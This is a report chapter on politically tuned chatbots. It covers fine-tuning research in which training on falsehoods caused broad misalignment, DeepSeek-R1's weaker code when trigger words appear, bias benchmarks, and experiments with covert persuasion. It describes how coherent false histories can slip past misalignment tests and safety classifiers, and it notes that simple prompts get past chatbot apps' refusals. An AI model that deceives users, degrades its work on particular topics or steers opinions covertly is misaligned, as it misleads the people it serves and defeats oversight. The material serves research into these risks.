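The difference was much smaller with left-leaning examples. The prompt alone moved answers on every subject by between 0.12 and 0.19. Fine-tuning reliably added to that shift on seven of the ten subjects, and never by more than about 0.10. Amplification therefore appeared mainly when a left-leaning model was trained on right-leaning material. Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as a low-compute preview of fine-tuning's effects, but on criminal justice it would have misled a developer of Econ-Right about the direction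 of the change.

Prompting also failed to reproduce the original emergent misalignment. When the team put examples of insecure code in the prompt, the model's alignment score averaged 94 out of 100, compared with 88 for the fine-tuned model. However, Nikita Afonin and colleagues reported in 2026 that narrow examples in a prompt can make some models broadly misaligned. A bad prompt is still much easier to undo than bad training. If xAI was right to blame its instructions for Grok's posts in July 2025, deleting those instructions removed the cause. A slant in the weights remains whatever the prompt says, and every downloaded copy of the model includes it.

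### Training a model to assert what it disbelieves

The economics answers were all defensible, but a government or an owner might want to train a chatbot to state as fact something that the rest of its training contradicts. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such training in *Knowingly Wrong*, using false statements with no harmful content.

Researchers had Qwen3.6-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, write wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each level. At the mildest level, a trivia answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and at the worst, floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The fine-tuned models then answered unrelated questions designed to bring out malicious behaviour. Among models trained on wrong mathematics answers,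 the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to more than 60% at the worst. The models' general ability declined very little.

The researchers attribute this to a conflict inside the model. After training, it wrote wrong answers in free responses but still gave the true answer a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. The more strongly the original model had disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became. That doesn't prove disbelief is the cause, because the least believable answers were also the most absurd, and learning to write nonsense could itself cause misalignment.

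A second experiment avoids much of this problem by changing one fact at a time. The team took 12 recent events for which the model strongly preferred the true outcome, and created two kinds of training data that taught the same false one. For the first kind, they instructed the model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described a coherent world in which the falsehood was true and told the model that it knew this. They removed the instructions before training, so the model saw only questions and answers. The coherent story caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and a probe of internal activity suggested that most of the models trained on it believed the falsehood. Among the models trained on bare assertions, those that still believed the truth were the most misaligned.

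A widely used safety classifier catches openly harmful advice well but largely missed the danger in the false-fact sets, flagging at most 2.2% of the examples in any of them.

This study used false statements about sums, recipes and current events, and did not test political tuning. It leaves censorship to future work, since training a model to avoid a subject differs from training it to assert a falsehood. The 60% figure also comes from training on worked solutions so bad that nobody would use them to train a commercial product.

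If the result did carry over, political tuning would be riskiest when it contradicts well-documented facts. Training a model to deny a famous massacre or the result of an election could make it less trustworthy on other subjects. Training it to argue for or against rent control should be much safer, since neither position contradicts an established fact. The effect of the coherent story is more troubling, because a propagandist could avoid much of the misalignment by supplying a complete false history instead of a list of required denials. The resulting model would be more deeply wrong about the history, but a test for general misalignment would be less likely to catch it because it would behave better on unrelated questions.

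### Human-written training text

Most of these experiments used training examples written by a language model, and text written by people seems to have a different effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the internal features behind emergent misalignment. They found stories about villains, domination and cruelty. Fine-tuning on these documents did not produce a villainous model, which suggests that content is not all that matters.

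Training on the villainous documents did not reliably produce misaligned answers. Even after the team cleaned up the documents and added a matching question to each, at most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and the model that reached this figure was incoherent about a third of the time. When a language model wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, training on these raised the share to about 10%, with far less incoherence. Random documents rewritten in the same way had a weaker effect, so the villainous content mattered too. The researchers can't yet say whether the stronger effect comes mainly from the question-and-answer form or from something about how language models write.

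Wang and colleagues got similar results with human-written data, including insecure code and incorrect answers. After they excluded incoherent models, under 1% of answers were misaligned, and the toxic-persona feature's activation stayed low. They also found that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it in a model trained on 6,000 insecure ones.

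These findings reduce the concern that training a chatbot on newspaper editorials will make it malicious, but they are less reassuring about ideological generalisation. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on question-and-answer pages from American think tanks, almost entirely in the original wording. Text from three right-leaning organisations, including the Heritage Foundation, moved the model 0.07 to the right on average, and text from two left-leaning ones moved it 0.11 to the left. Highly extreme answers to the hard questions rose from 0.4% to 24.7% with the right-leaning text and to 5.1% with the left-leaning text.

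Vetter and colleagues counted malicious answers to eight questions and excluded incoherent ones, whereas Graham and colleagues measured political lean and extremity without excluding incoherent answers. The think-tank pages were also written as questions and answers, unlike most web documents. A model can evidently absorb a political outlook from human writing without becoming generally malevolent. However, the think-tank test is a weak measure of how far the outlook spreads, because the pages were openly political and some covered the same subjects as the test questions.

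### DeepSeek and the trigger words

Chinese developers have to keep their models within the government's content rules, so their products are an obvious place to look for side effects outside the laboratory. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when a request mentions a subject that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. For example, a login page written for a Uyghur community group might be easier to break into than the same page written for a football club.

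Botcrawl's *DeepSeek-R1 Generates Insecure Code When Political Triggers Are Present* reports that the test covered 50 coding tasks and more than 30,000 prompts. When the prompts contained no sensitive words, 19% of R1's code had vulnerabilities. Certain words, such as "Tibet" and "Uyghur", increased the rate of severe vulnerabilities by up to 50%. If that is a relative increase on the 19%, as seems likely, the worst case is about 28%. That would be a serious defect, but a much smaller one than "50%" might suggest.

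CrowdStrike considered it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately taught R1 to sabotage code. It suggested that training for political loyalty might have had this effect by accident, and that this "might be an instance of emergent misalignment" (quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*). The label fits loosely at best, because emergent misalignment is a broad change in behaviour, whereas R1's code got worse when particular words appeared. The model may simply have learned to associate those words with refusals and evasive answers, and to do worse work when they appear.

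CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software, so it benefits from alarm about it. "Up to 50%" also describes only the worst trigger words, and the largest of many differences will look impressive partly by chance. The test was large, however, and *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) notes that it compared R1's code with that of other leading models. But CrowdStrike could not isolate the cause, because it had no copy of R1 without the political training. Isolating it would require training two copies of one model, one with the restrictions and one without, and giving both the same coding tasks.

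CrowdStrike's explanation also requires the restrictions to be in R1's weights, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to several models. R1's answers differed markedly from those of a mostly Western group of models, but the answers from a copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud service did not. Much of the restriction may come from the service around the model, or Amazon's copy may have been set up differently. But *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified an internal feature for agreement with the Chinese government in both R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, which suggests that at least some of the restriction comes from training.

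Newer Chinese models are still restricted, by more than one method. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how often models would help with factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests on other topics but only 18% of the China-critical ones. For Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the rate was 64 percentage points lower on China-critical requests, and Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts. Training a model to avoid the subject might make its code worse, but a filter like Moonshot's can't, because it doesn't change the weights.

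The closest controlled evidence is the maths test by Graham and colleagues, in which political fine-tuning barely changed accuracy. But the test used ordinary school problems about prices and quantities, with no politically charged words, and R1 wrote worse code when such words were present.

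## Measuring political slant, and why tests of the same model disagree

Graham and colleagues measured the politics of Google's Gemma with a grader's scores and with forced choices, and got different results. Tests of commercial chatbots disagree even more. Grok scored 96% for even-handedness in a test that Anthropic published in November 2025. In June 2026 The Washington Post found that when Grok argued only one side, it argued the left's slightly more often than the right's. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo made Grok choose between candidates in the US midterm elections, and it picked the Republican 92% of the time. All three results could be correct, because they come from different versions of Grok doing different tasks.

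### Political questionnaires

The simplest test is to give a model a political quiz written for people. In one such quiz, the Political Compass, respondents rate how much they agree with 62 propositions. Their answers are converted into an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to +10.

The website does not publish its scoring formula, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 sets of random answers. They found that 18 propositions affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about monopolies, affects neither. The economic score is noisy because it depends on so few propositions. Under the reconstructed weights, random answers produce economic scores with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so roughly a third of random runs would land more than 2 points from the centre. A single run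 that puts a model at −2 on economics is therefore weak evidence of an economic leaning.

The researchers then gave the quiz to eight Gemma and Qwen models in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of wording, answer format, option order and other details. Most models still scored as left-wing and libertarian on average. But the scores depended strongly on the phrasing of the instructions, the language, the answer format and whether the model reasoned in writing before choosing an option.

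A score near the centre is particularly hard to interpret. Suppose a small model always picks the first option. If the researchers reverse the options in half the runs, its choices cancel out and it scores near the centre. A model with strong left-wing views on some subjects and strong right-wing views on others can get the same score. The quiz has also changed little since 2001, and its zero point is not the average opinion of any real population.

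Quizzes are more useful for tracking one chatbot over time. Brookings found that only Grok, of the seven chatbots it tested, had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted.

### OpenAI's bias score

OpenAI objects that multiple-choice quizzes cover only a small part of what people ask. Its own test of about 500 questions uses open-ended answers instead. An LLM grader, GPT-5 thinking, checks each answer for the five failures described earlier and gives it an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

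OpenAI's older models scored 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3) at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The scores measure the degree of bias, so 0.1 doesn't mean that a tenth of the answers were biased. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. When the models were biased, they usually stated opinions as their own, covered one side more fully or amplified the user's emotional language.

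OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. "All responses" includes recipes, homework and computer code. If politics made up 1% of the traffic, the biased share of political answers could be as high as

0.01% ÷ 1% = 1%

OpenAI's figure allows for up to 100,000 biased answers in every billion, or 0.01%. If only 0.1% of answers were about politics, up to 10% of those could be biased. OpenAI doesn't give the real share of political answers, so we can't work out from its figure how often someone who asks about politics gets a biased answer.

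The test leaves out web search, a serious gap now that chatbots search so often, and OpenAI published results only for its own models. The grader also scores one answer at a time, so it can miss an answer that seems reasonable by itself but is much less generous than the one the model would have given to the other side.

### Matched requests

Anthropic's test checks for that kind of difference by sending a model two requests on the same subject from opposing sides, such as for persuasive essays on the Democrats' and the Republicans' healthcare policies. An LLM grader then judges whether the two answers are equally deep, engaged and well supported. Three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine types of task.

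Anthropic scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, GPT-5 at 89% and Meta's Llama 4 at 66%. It considers the top four scores too close to rank. It also measured how often each model acknowledged counterarguments and how often each refused. Among the four models whose counterargument figures it gave in its text, the rate ranged from 46% for Opus 4.1 to 31% for Llama 4. Llama 4 refused 9% of the time, and Grok almost never did.

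A model can get a perfect score for even-handedness by writing excellent propaganda for both sides. The score also doesn't show which way a model leans, so Llama's 66% could reflect worse essays for either side. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and it warns that such differences can affect the results. The test covers mostly American politics and only the first reply in a conversation.

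### Covert political bias

In May 2026, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a stricter version of the paired test in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They tested for covert political bias, meaning unequal framing or effort across matched political requests, without any stated opinion. In their main example, GPT-5.5 criticised Christianity at length, with headings on institutional abuse, colonialism and moral hypocrisy. When asked to do the same for Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack", criticised particular laws and movements instead, and added that Muslims are diverse. A reader who saw only one of these answers might find it sensible.

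The test has 50 pairs of left-coded and right-coded subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. For each pair, the researchers ask the model to describe both subjects as good, bad, right and wrong, in five different wordings, which makes 1,000 pairs of requests. An LLM grader then produces two scores:

- **Sentiment Consistency** measures whether the framing is equally favourable. The grader reads both answers together and looks for 38 techniques, such as loaded words, selective evidence and caveats that appear on only one side.
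- **Helpfulness Consistency** measures whether the answers do what the user asked. The grader scores each answer separately, and the researchers average the results.

A model can do well on either score and still do badly on the other. If it hedges every answer, it will score well on sentiment because it frames both sides almost identically, but its answers won't help anyone. A model that argues enthusiastically for whatever the user asks will score well on helpfulness, though its rhetoric may still be slanted.

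The name "Helpfulness Consistency" is misleading, because the score measures the average level of help and doesn't compare the two sides. A model that gives both sides half the help they want scores 50%, while one that gives the left all the help it wants and the right only half scores 75%. Only a score close to 100% guarantees equal treatment.

### Training against covert bias

The researchers also used these ideas to train a model with a method they call Political Consistency Training. They took about 500 political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and wrote two kinds of request. Helpfulness requests ask how good or bad a position or person is, and sentiment requests ask the model to tell the user about a topic. For each sentiment request, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. During training, Gemini placed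 the model's answer on a scale between those two.

The model learns by reinforcement learning, with this reward for an answer y to a request x:

r(y | x) = r_help(h(y)), if x is a helpfulness request

r(y | x) = r_bias(b(y)) × r_aux(h_aux(y)), if x is a sentiment request

Here h(y) is a helpfulness score from 0 to 5, which earns between −4 points for a refusal and +2 for a thoughtful, direct answer. The bias score b(y) runs from 1 (left) to 5 (right). The midpoint earns 4 points, a score one step to either side earns 2, and either extreme earns 1. The auxiliary score h_aux(y) measures whether a balanced answer is also useful. A broken answer earns 0 points, a noncommittal one earns 1, and a helpful one earns 3.

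The second formula multiplies its two parts, so a model can't score well by being vague. A balanced, useful answer scores 4 × 3 = 12. A balanced but vague answer scores 4 × 1 = 4, less than the 2 × 3 = 6 for a useful answer with a slight slant.

The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B this way and had GPT-5.5 grade the results. Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The last column of the table shows how the models did when the researchers reran Anthropic's paired test.

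| Model | Sentiment | Helpfulness | Anthropic's test, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

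These are large gains from about 1,000 training requests, and they put a small model ahead of all the commercial ones. The improvement on Anthropic's test matters most, because the researchers did not write it and its requests are quite different. The training also moved Qwen's own policy preferences towards the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7.

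A system prompt did not have the same effect. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, its sentiment score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Many answers went from fully helpful to partly helpful. The grader treats hedges and caveats as unhelpful, but some readers would welcome them, so whether the drop is a loss depends on what the user wants.

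The method also depends on how Gemini portrays left-wing and right-wing views. If its right-wing samples are milder than its left-wing ones, the midpoint between them will be too far left, and the trained model will learn to treat that slant as balanced. The researchers checked the samples with another LLM grader but have not tried samples written by people.

A deeper objection is that the test assumes both members of each pair deserve equal treatment, which is often what people disagree about. One pair matches Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, with Nick Fuentes, a far-right one, and another matches empathy with logic. A model that is harsher about Fuentes than about Piker loses marks, even if Fuentes has said worse things.

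### Asking the public

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer asked Americans to judge slant instead of using LLM graders. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed people the anonymised answers in pairs. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, or 18 each.

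Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business reported that people rated nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the slant people saw, especially among Republicans.

The agreement between the parties is good evidence that readers notice the usual lean. But people can see slant in an accurate statement that happens to suit one party. Because they rate the response they are shown, they may also miss an omission, or a difference in effort that shows up only when matched requests are compared.

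### The Washington Post's test

The Washington Post's June 2026 test also used questions designed by researchers, apparently the same 30. The Post asked six models to answer each question in 30 words or fewer. A reporter then noted whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The table takes its percentages from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (2026) and its model versions from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

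| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Grok's figures correspond to 12 left-only answers, 10 right-only answers and 8 with both, out of 30. The finding that Grok leans left therefore depends on a difference of two answers, which could easily be chance. Gemini nearly always gave both sides, whereas Grok took one side in almost three-quarters of its answers, split fairly evenly between left and right. Mediaite called both chatbots "by far the most balanced", but someone who asked Grok a single question was more likely to get a one-sided answer than someone who asked Claude.

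The 30-word limit had a large effect. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, an article on the forum LessWrong, repeats the test under different conditions. With the Post's full instructions, the results were similar. Without the word limit, GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell to 62.0%, and without any of the instructions it fell to 34.0%. The replication then dropped questions with a fringe option, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, and kept only those where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans the right-leaning one. On these, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers 15.8% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 never did.

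One of the Post's instructions was not to give "the essay" a title. This instruction seemed to make one-sided answers more common, perhaps because essays usually argue for something, but the difference was within the margin of error.

The replication shows that the 80% figure is weak evidence about ordinary conversations, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is neutral. Under a stricter scoring method that also counted which side an answer preferred, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. One commenter on the post argued that a model could pass the Post's test without being neutral if it always mentioned both sides and then chose the left-wing policy.

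Presenting both sides is not always desirable. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquering new territory, and the test counted this as balance. The Decoder also objected that some positions the test counts as right-leaning conflict with scientific consensus.

### Forcing a vote

In Convovo's test, researchers asked models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and ruled out balanced answers by telling them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026). The two models agreed in fewer than 10% of races.

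A forced choice shows the direction of a preference but not its strength. A model that finds the Republican very slightly better in every race will recommend Republicans 100% of the time, as will one that strongly favors them, so a small lean can produce an extreme score. But voters also choose one candidate or another, and a slight, consistent preference could matter if many of them took the model's advice.

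The researchers sent their questions through the companies' APIs, but the consumer apps refused to answer them. OpenAI said this made the test a poor guide to what people see in ChatGPT. Tapan Parikh, who led the study, replied that simple prompts could get past the apps' refusals and that the recommendations then largely matched those in the study. He was more concerned that the same preferences could affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election.

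Web search also affects the results, since Grok mostly refused to choose without it. In a study of Japan's February 2026 election, five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to imaginary voters with left-leaning views. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* attributes the results to which sources the models could reach. The results of a voting-advice test may therefore depend as much on what is openly available online as on the model.

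### How reliable are LLM graders?

OpenAI, Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety all use one language model to grade another, which is cheap and fast. Model graders are good at concrete questions. In the replication of the Post's test, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the newspaper's reporter on 178 of 180 labels, but deciding whether an answer contains a right-leaning argument is fairly easy. The graders disagreed more over answers that mentioned such an argument and then dismissed it.

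Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual judgments about even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. That sounds impressive, but most pairs pass the test, so graders will often agree by chance. The six models' scores average about 90%. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

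The models did better than that, but by much less than it would seem from the 92% figure. If the human graders also passed about 90% of pairs, they barely beat chance. That may be due more to the vagueness of even-handedness than to the graders themselves.

The graders' disagreements followed a pattern. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude gave more weight than GPT-5 did to whether two answers were equal in substance and presentation.

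The Center for AI Safety repeated its test with four graders and reported that the ranking of the models stayed the same. The retrained Qwen always came first, but the order of the other models changed. Among the six rival models that all four graders scored, GPT-5.5 had the best average when it graded itself and the fourth-best under each of the other three graders. The gaps were small, so this may not be favouritism, but rankings of commercial models by a single grader deserve little trust.

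Graders can also agree with one another and all be wrong. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), models classifying news articles often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content and only 2.0% of far-right content. A developer who trained a chatbot to satisfy a grader with the same bias would push neutral answers to the right. Language models are also poor substitutes for the public. Hall told Stanford Graduate School of Business that AI can't yet accurately predict how users will perceive an answer.

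### Why Grok's results conflict

The following table puts Grok's main results side by side.

| Test | Version | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Grok 4 | Help both sides of matched requests | 96% even-handed |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2026 | Grok 4.3 | The same requests | 53% even-handed |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2026 | Grok 4.3 | Choose between pairs of US policies | +3.0, right of centre |
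| The Washington Post, June 2026 | Grok 4.3 | Answer 30 questions in 30 words each | 40% left only, 33% right only |
| Convovo, October 2026 | Grok 4.7 | Name one candidate | 92% Republican |

Tests of Grok disagree partly because the name covers several models. On the Center for AI Safety's test, the average of the two consistency scores was 50.5% for Grok 4, 67.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 60.1% for Grok 4.2 and 48.4% for Grok 4.3. A result for one version can be badly out of date a few months later.

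But the change from Grok 4 to Grok 4.3 doesn't easily explain the fall from 96% to 53% on Anthropic's requests, because the two versions did about equally well on the other test. Scores in the rerun weren't low in general either, since recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all got 90% or 91%. The system prompt could be responsible, because Anthropic tested Grok with xAI's prompt and the Center for AI Safety seems to have used the API without it. Yet when The New York Times tried Grok without xAI's political instructions in 2025, its answers became more neutral, which is evidence against this explanation. Running Grok 4.3 on the same requests with and without its prompt would test whether the prompt matters.

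The wording of a request also affects the score. Grok 4.3's sentiment score was 47.2% when the researchers asked it to write a paragraph describing how good or bad something was, and 7.2% when they asked it to "tell me" the same thing.

The rest of the conflict comes from what the tests measure. The same version, Grok 4.3, preferred somewhat right-wing policies when it had to choose, but gave slightly more left-leaning arguments when it had 30 words to answer a question. A lawyer who votes Republican can write equally good briefs for either party and summarise a debate fairly, so tests of the lawyer's vote, briefs and summaries would give three different results. Tests of a chatbot can differ in the same way.

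### Neutrality as equal approval

None of these tests establishes what a neutral answer would be. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. Under this standard, the best answer to a controversial question is the one that the largest possible share of people surveyed on each side would say fairly includes their view, provided that share is the same on every side. They aren't asked whether they agree with the answer or would have written it themselves.

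Suppose that 80% of liberals and 30% of conservatives approve of one answer about gun control, 55% of each group approve of a second, and 20% of each approve of a third. Stray's rule selects the second answer. The first has the highest approval from any one group, but conservatives would feel left out, and the third is equally unpopular with both groups.

Read strictly, the rule could give odd results, such as ranking an answer with 40% approval on each side above one with 60% and 58% because the second pair is not quite equal. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once, which suggests the sensible alternative of choosing the answer whose lowest approval rate is highest.

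The definition has two advantages over the tests above. It doesn't need a grader's idea of the political centre, and it allows an answer to change people's minds as long as they consider it fair. Stray rejects the idea that a neutral chatbot should never persuade anyone, because a model trained that way might hide good arguments or lie to keep people's opinions fixed.

Someone still has to decide who the sides are and which views are too marginal to include. Stray's example of a marginal view is the flat-Earth case, which would be tiresome to present every time the shape of the Earth came up. People tend to see even careful reporting on bitter conflicts as biased against them, so the best available answer about the war in Gaza might win only 20% approval from each side. Surveys are also expensive. Stray hopes that a language model could learn to predict the results, but Hall says AI can't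 yet do this accurately.

Westwood and colleagues came closest to this standard, but they asked people how slanted an answer was, and a reader can find an answer slanted while agreeing that it includes their view. The Post's count of answers that presented both sides is a rougher substitute, because an answer could be counted even if it gave the other side only a single dismissive sentence.

### What the answers can't reveal

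Testing a chatbot's answers can't show what its developer intended. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles", but in the Post's test Arya gave only left-leaning arguments half the time and only right-leaning ones 3% of the time.

On trans rights, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position that matched Musk's, which The Decoder saw as a sign that someone had deliberately intervened. That is plausible given what xAI did in 2025, but the answer would look the same if the model had picked up the position from Musk's posts or from the sources it found. Grok 4, for example, searched for Musk's opinions without being instructed to.

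Evidence of intent has to come from inside the company, from sources such as its instructions, its training targets and its records of who changed what. Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the University of Michigan, asked for some of this in response to the Post's findings. Hindi (2026) reported in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* that she wants companies to be clear about the values behind their chatbots, so that people can tell what kind of tool they are using.

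## Whether a slanted chatbot changes what people think

The claim that political tuning is dangerous even when it works as intended depends partly on whether slanted answers change people's minds. A chatbot can show a strong political slant in tests and still have little effect on its users' opinions. Researchers have measured this effect by asking people for their opinions after they used slanted models. The results range from no detectable change to a shift of 21 percentage points.

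### Short conversations

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each person talked to a version of GPT-3.5 with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. Hidden instructions produced the slant, and participants learned of it only at the end.

In one task, people discussed obscure subjects with a model, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than a standard marriage. They rated their opinions before and after on a seven-point scale, and usually moved towards the model's side, even when that was the other party's. Among Democrats discussing subjects that liberals tend to support, the odds of a larger shift to the right were about four times as high with the conservative model as with the neutral one (log-odds coefficient 1.44, e^1.44 ≈ 4.2).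 The liberal model had no extra effect on those subjects, because the neutral model had already moved people to the left.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing a city's spare money. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7, and gave the money to veterans and public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal model moved about as much money the other way. The slanted models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things, such as citizens' safety or a more equitable society.

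These are large effects for conversations that averaged five exchanges. But few people have firm views on covenant marriage, nobody had a stake in the imaginary city, and the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards.

Most commercial chatbots have no instruction to take a side. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested whether the political lean they show without one is enough to change voters' preferences. They had 695 registered voters discuss the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in a five-exchange conversation with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4. Another 240 wrote down their own thoughts instead. Before and after the conversation, participants divided 100 points between the candidates to show their preference.

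Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4, while his lead in an imaginary vote grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The lead grew more because anyone who gives Biden over 50 points counts as a whole vote, so a neutral voter who moves from 50 to 55 has the same effect as one who moves to 100. About a quarter of the neutral participants moved towards Biden. The change in the average is a better measure of how far people moved, and it was between 1.5 and 2.3 points compared with the writing group.

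Aldahoul and colleagues found no such effect in an experiment with 1,523 people. Participants talked to a model for three minutes about gun control, immigration, policing or taxes, then said whether they supported a proposal. The researchers chose the models that leaned furthest left or right on each subject. When they told these models only to stay on topic, the estimated effect was −0.2 percentage points, and the researchers could rule out the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. When they used a system prompt to tell the same models to argue for one side, opinions moved 10.6 points further towards that side.

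The two results may both be right. Potter and colleagues' 100-point scale can detect small movements that a single choice between "support" and "oppose" would miss. Their models also consistently favoured Biden in conversation, while in Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, unsteered conversations ended on the side the model was supposed to favour only 50% of the time. A lean that appears in forced choices may hardly show in ordinary use, as with Tam's Llama model.

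The usual lean can also affect people who only read what a model writes. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, gave 1,912 people summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. On related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, people who read GPT-4o's ordinary summaries answered 0.1 points further left on a five-point scale than people who read Wikipedia's. All the summaries were factually accurate, but deliberately liberal ones moved readers 0.21 points left and deliberately conservative ones moved them 0.11 points right. The comparison doesn't show how far either GPT-4o or Wikipedia is from neutral.

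Writing tools can have a similar influence. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments, with 2,582 participants, on autocomplete that made biased suggestions as people typed. In a later survey, those who had used it had moved towards the model's position. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

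### Eight weeks of covert argument

The history study's senior author, Daniel Karell, called its effects modest but said they could compound with frequent use, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the longest test of this so far in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service, based on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and had participants use it normally for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

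For the next eight weeks, the first group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. It could raise UBI only in passing, and only when the topic fit naturally into the conversation, such as after a question about jobs. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of those groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

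Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects amounted to 1 and 21 percentage points of support, respectively. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. The combined score from three questions gives slightly stronger evidence that the covert argument had any effect.

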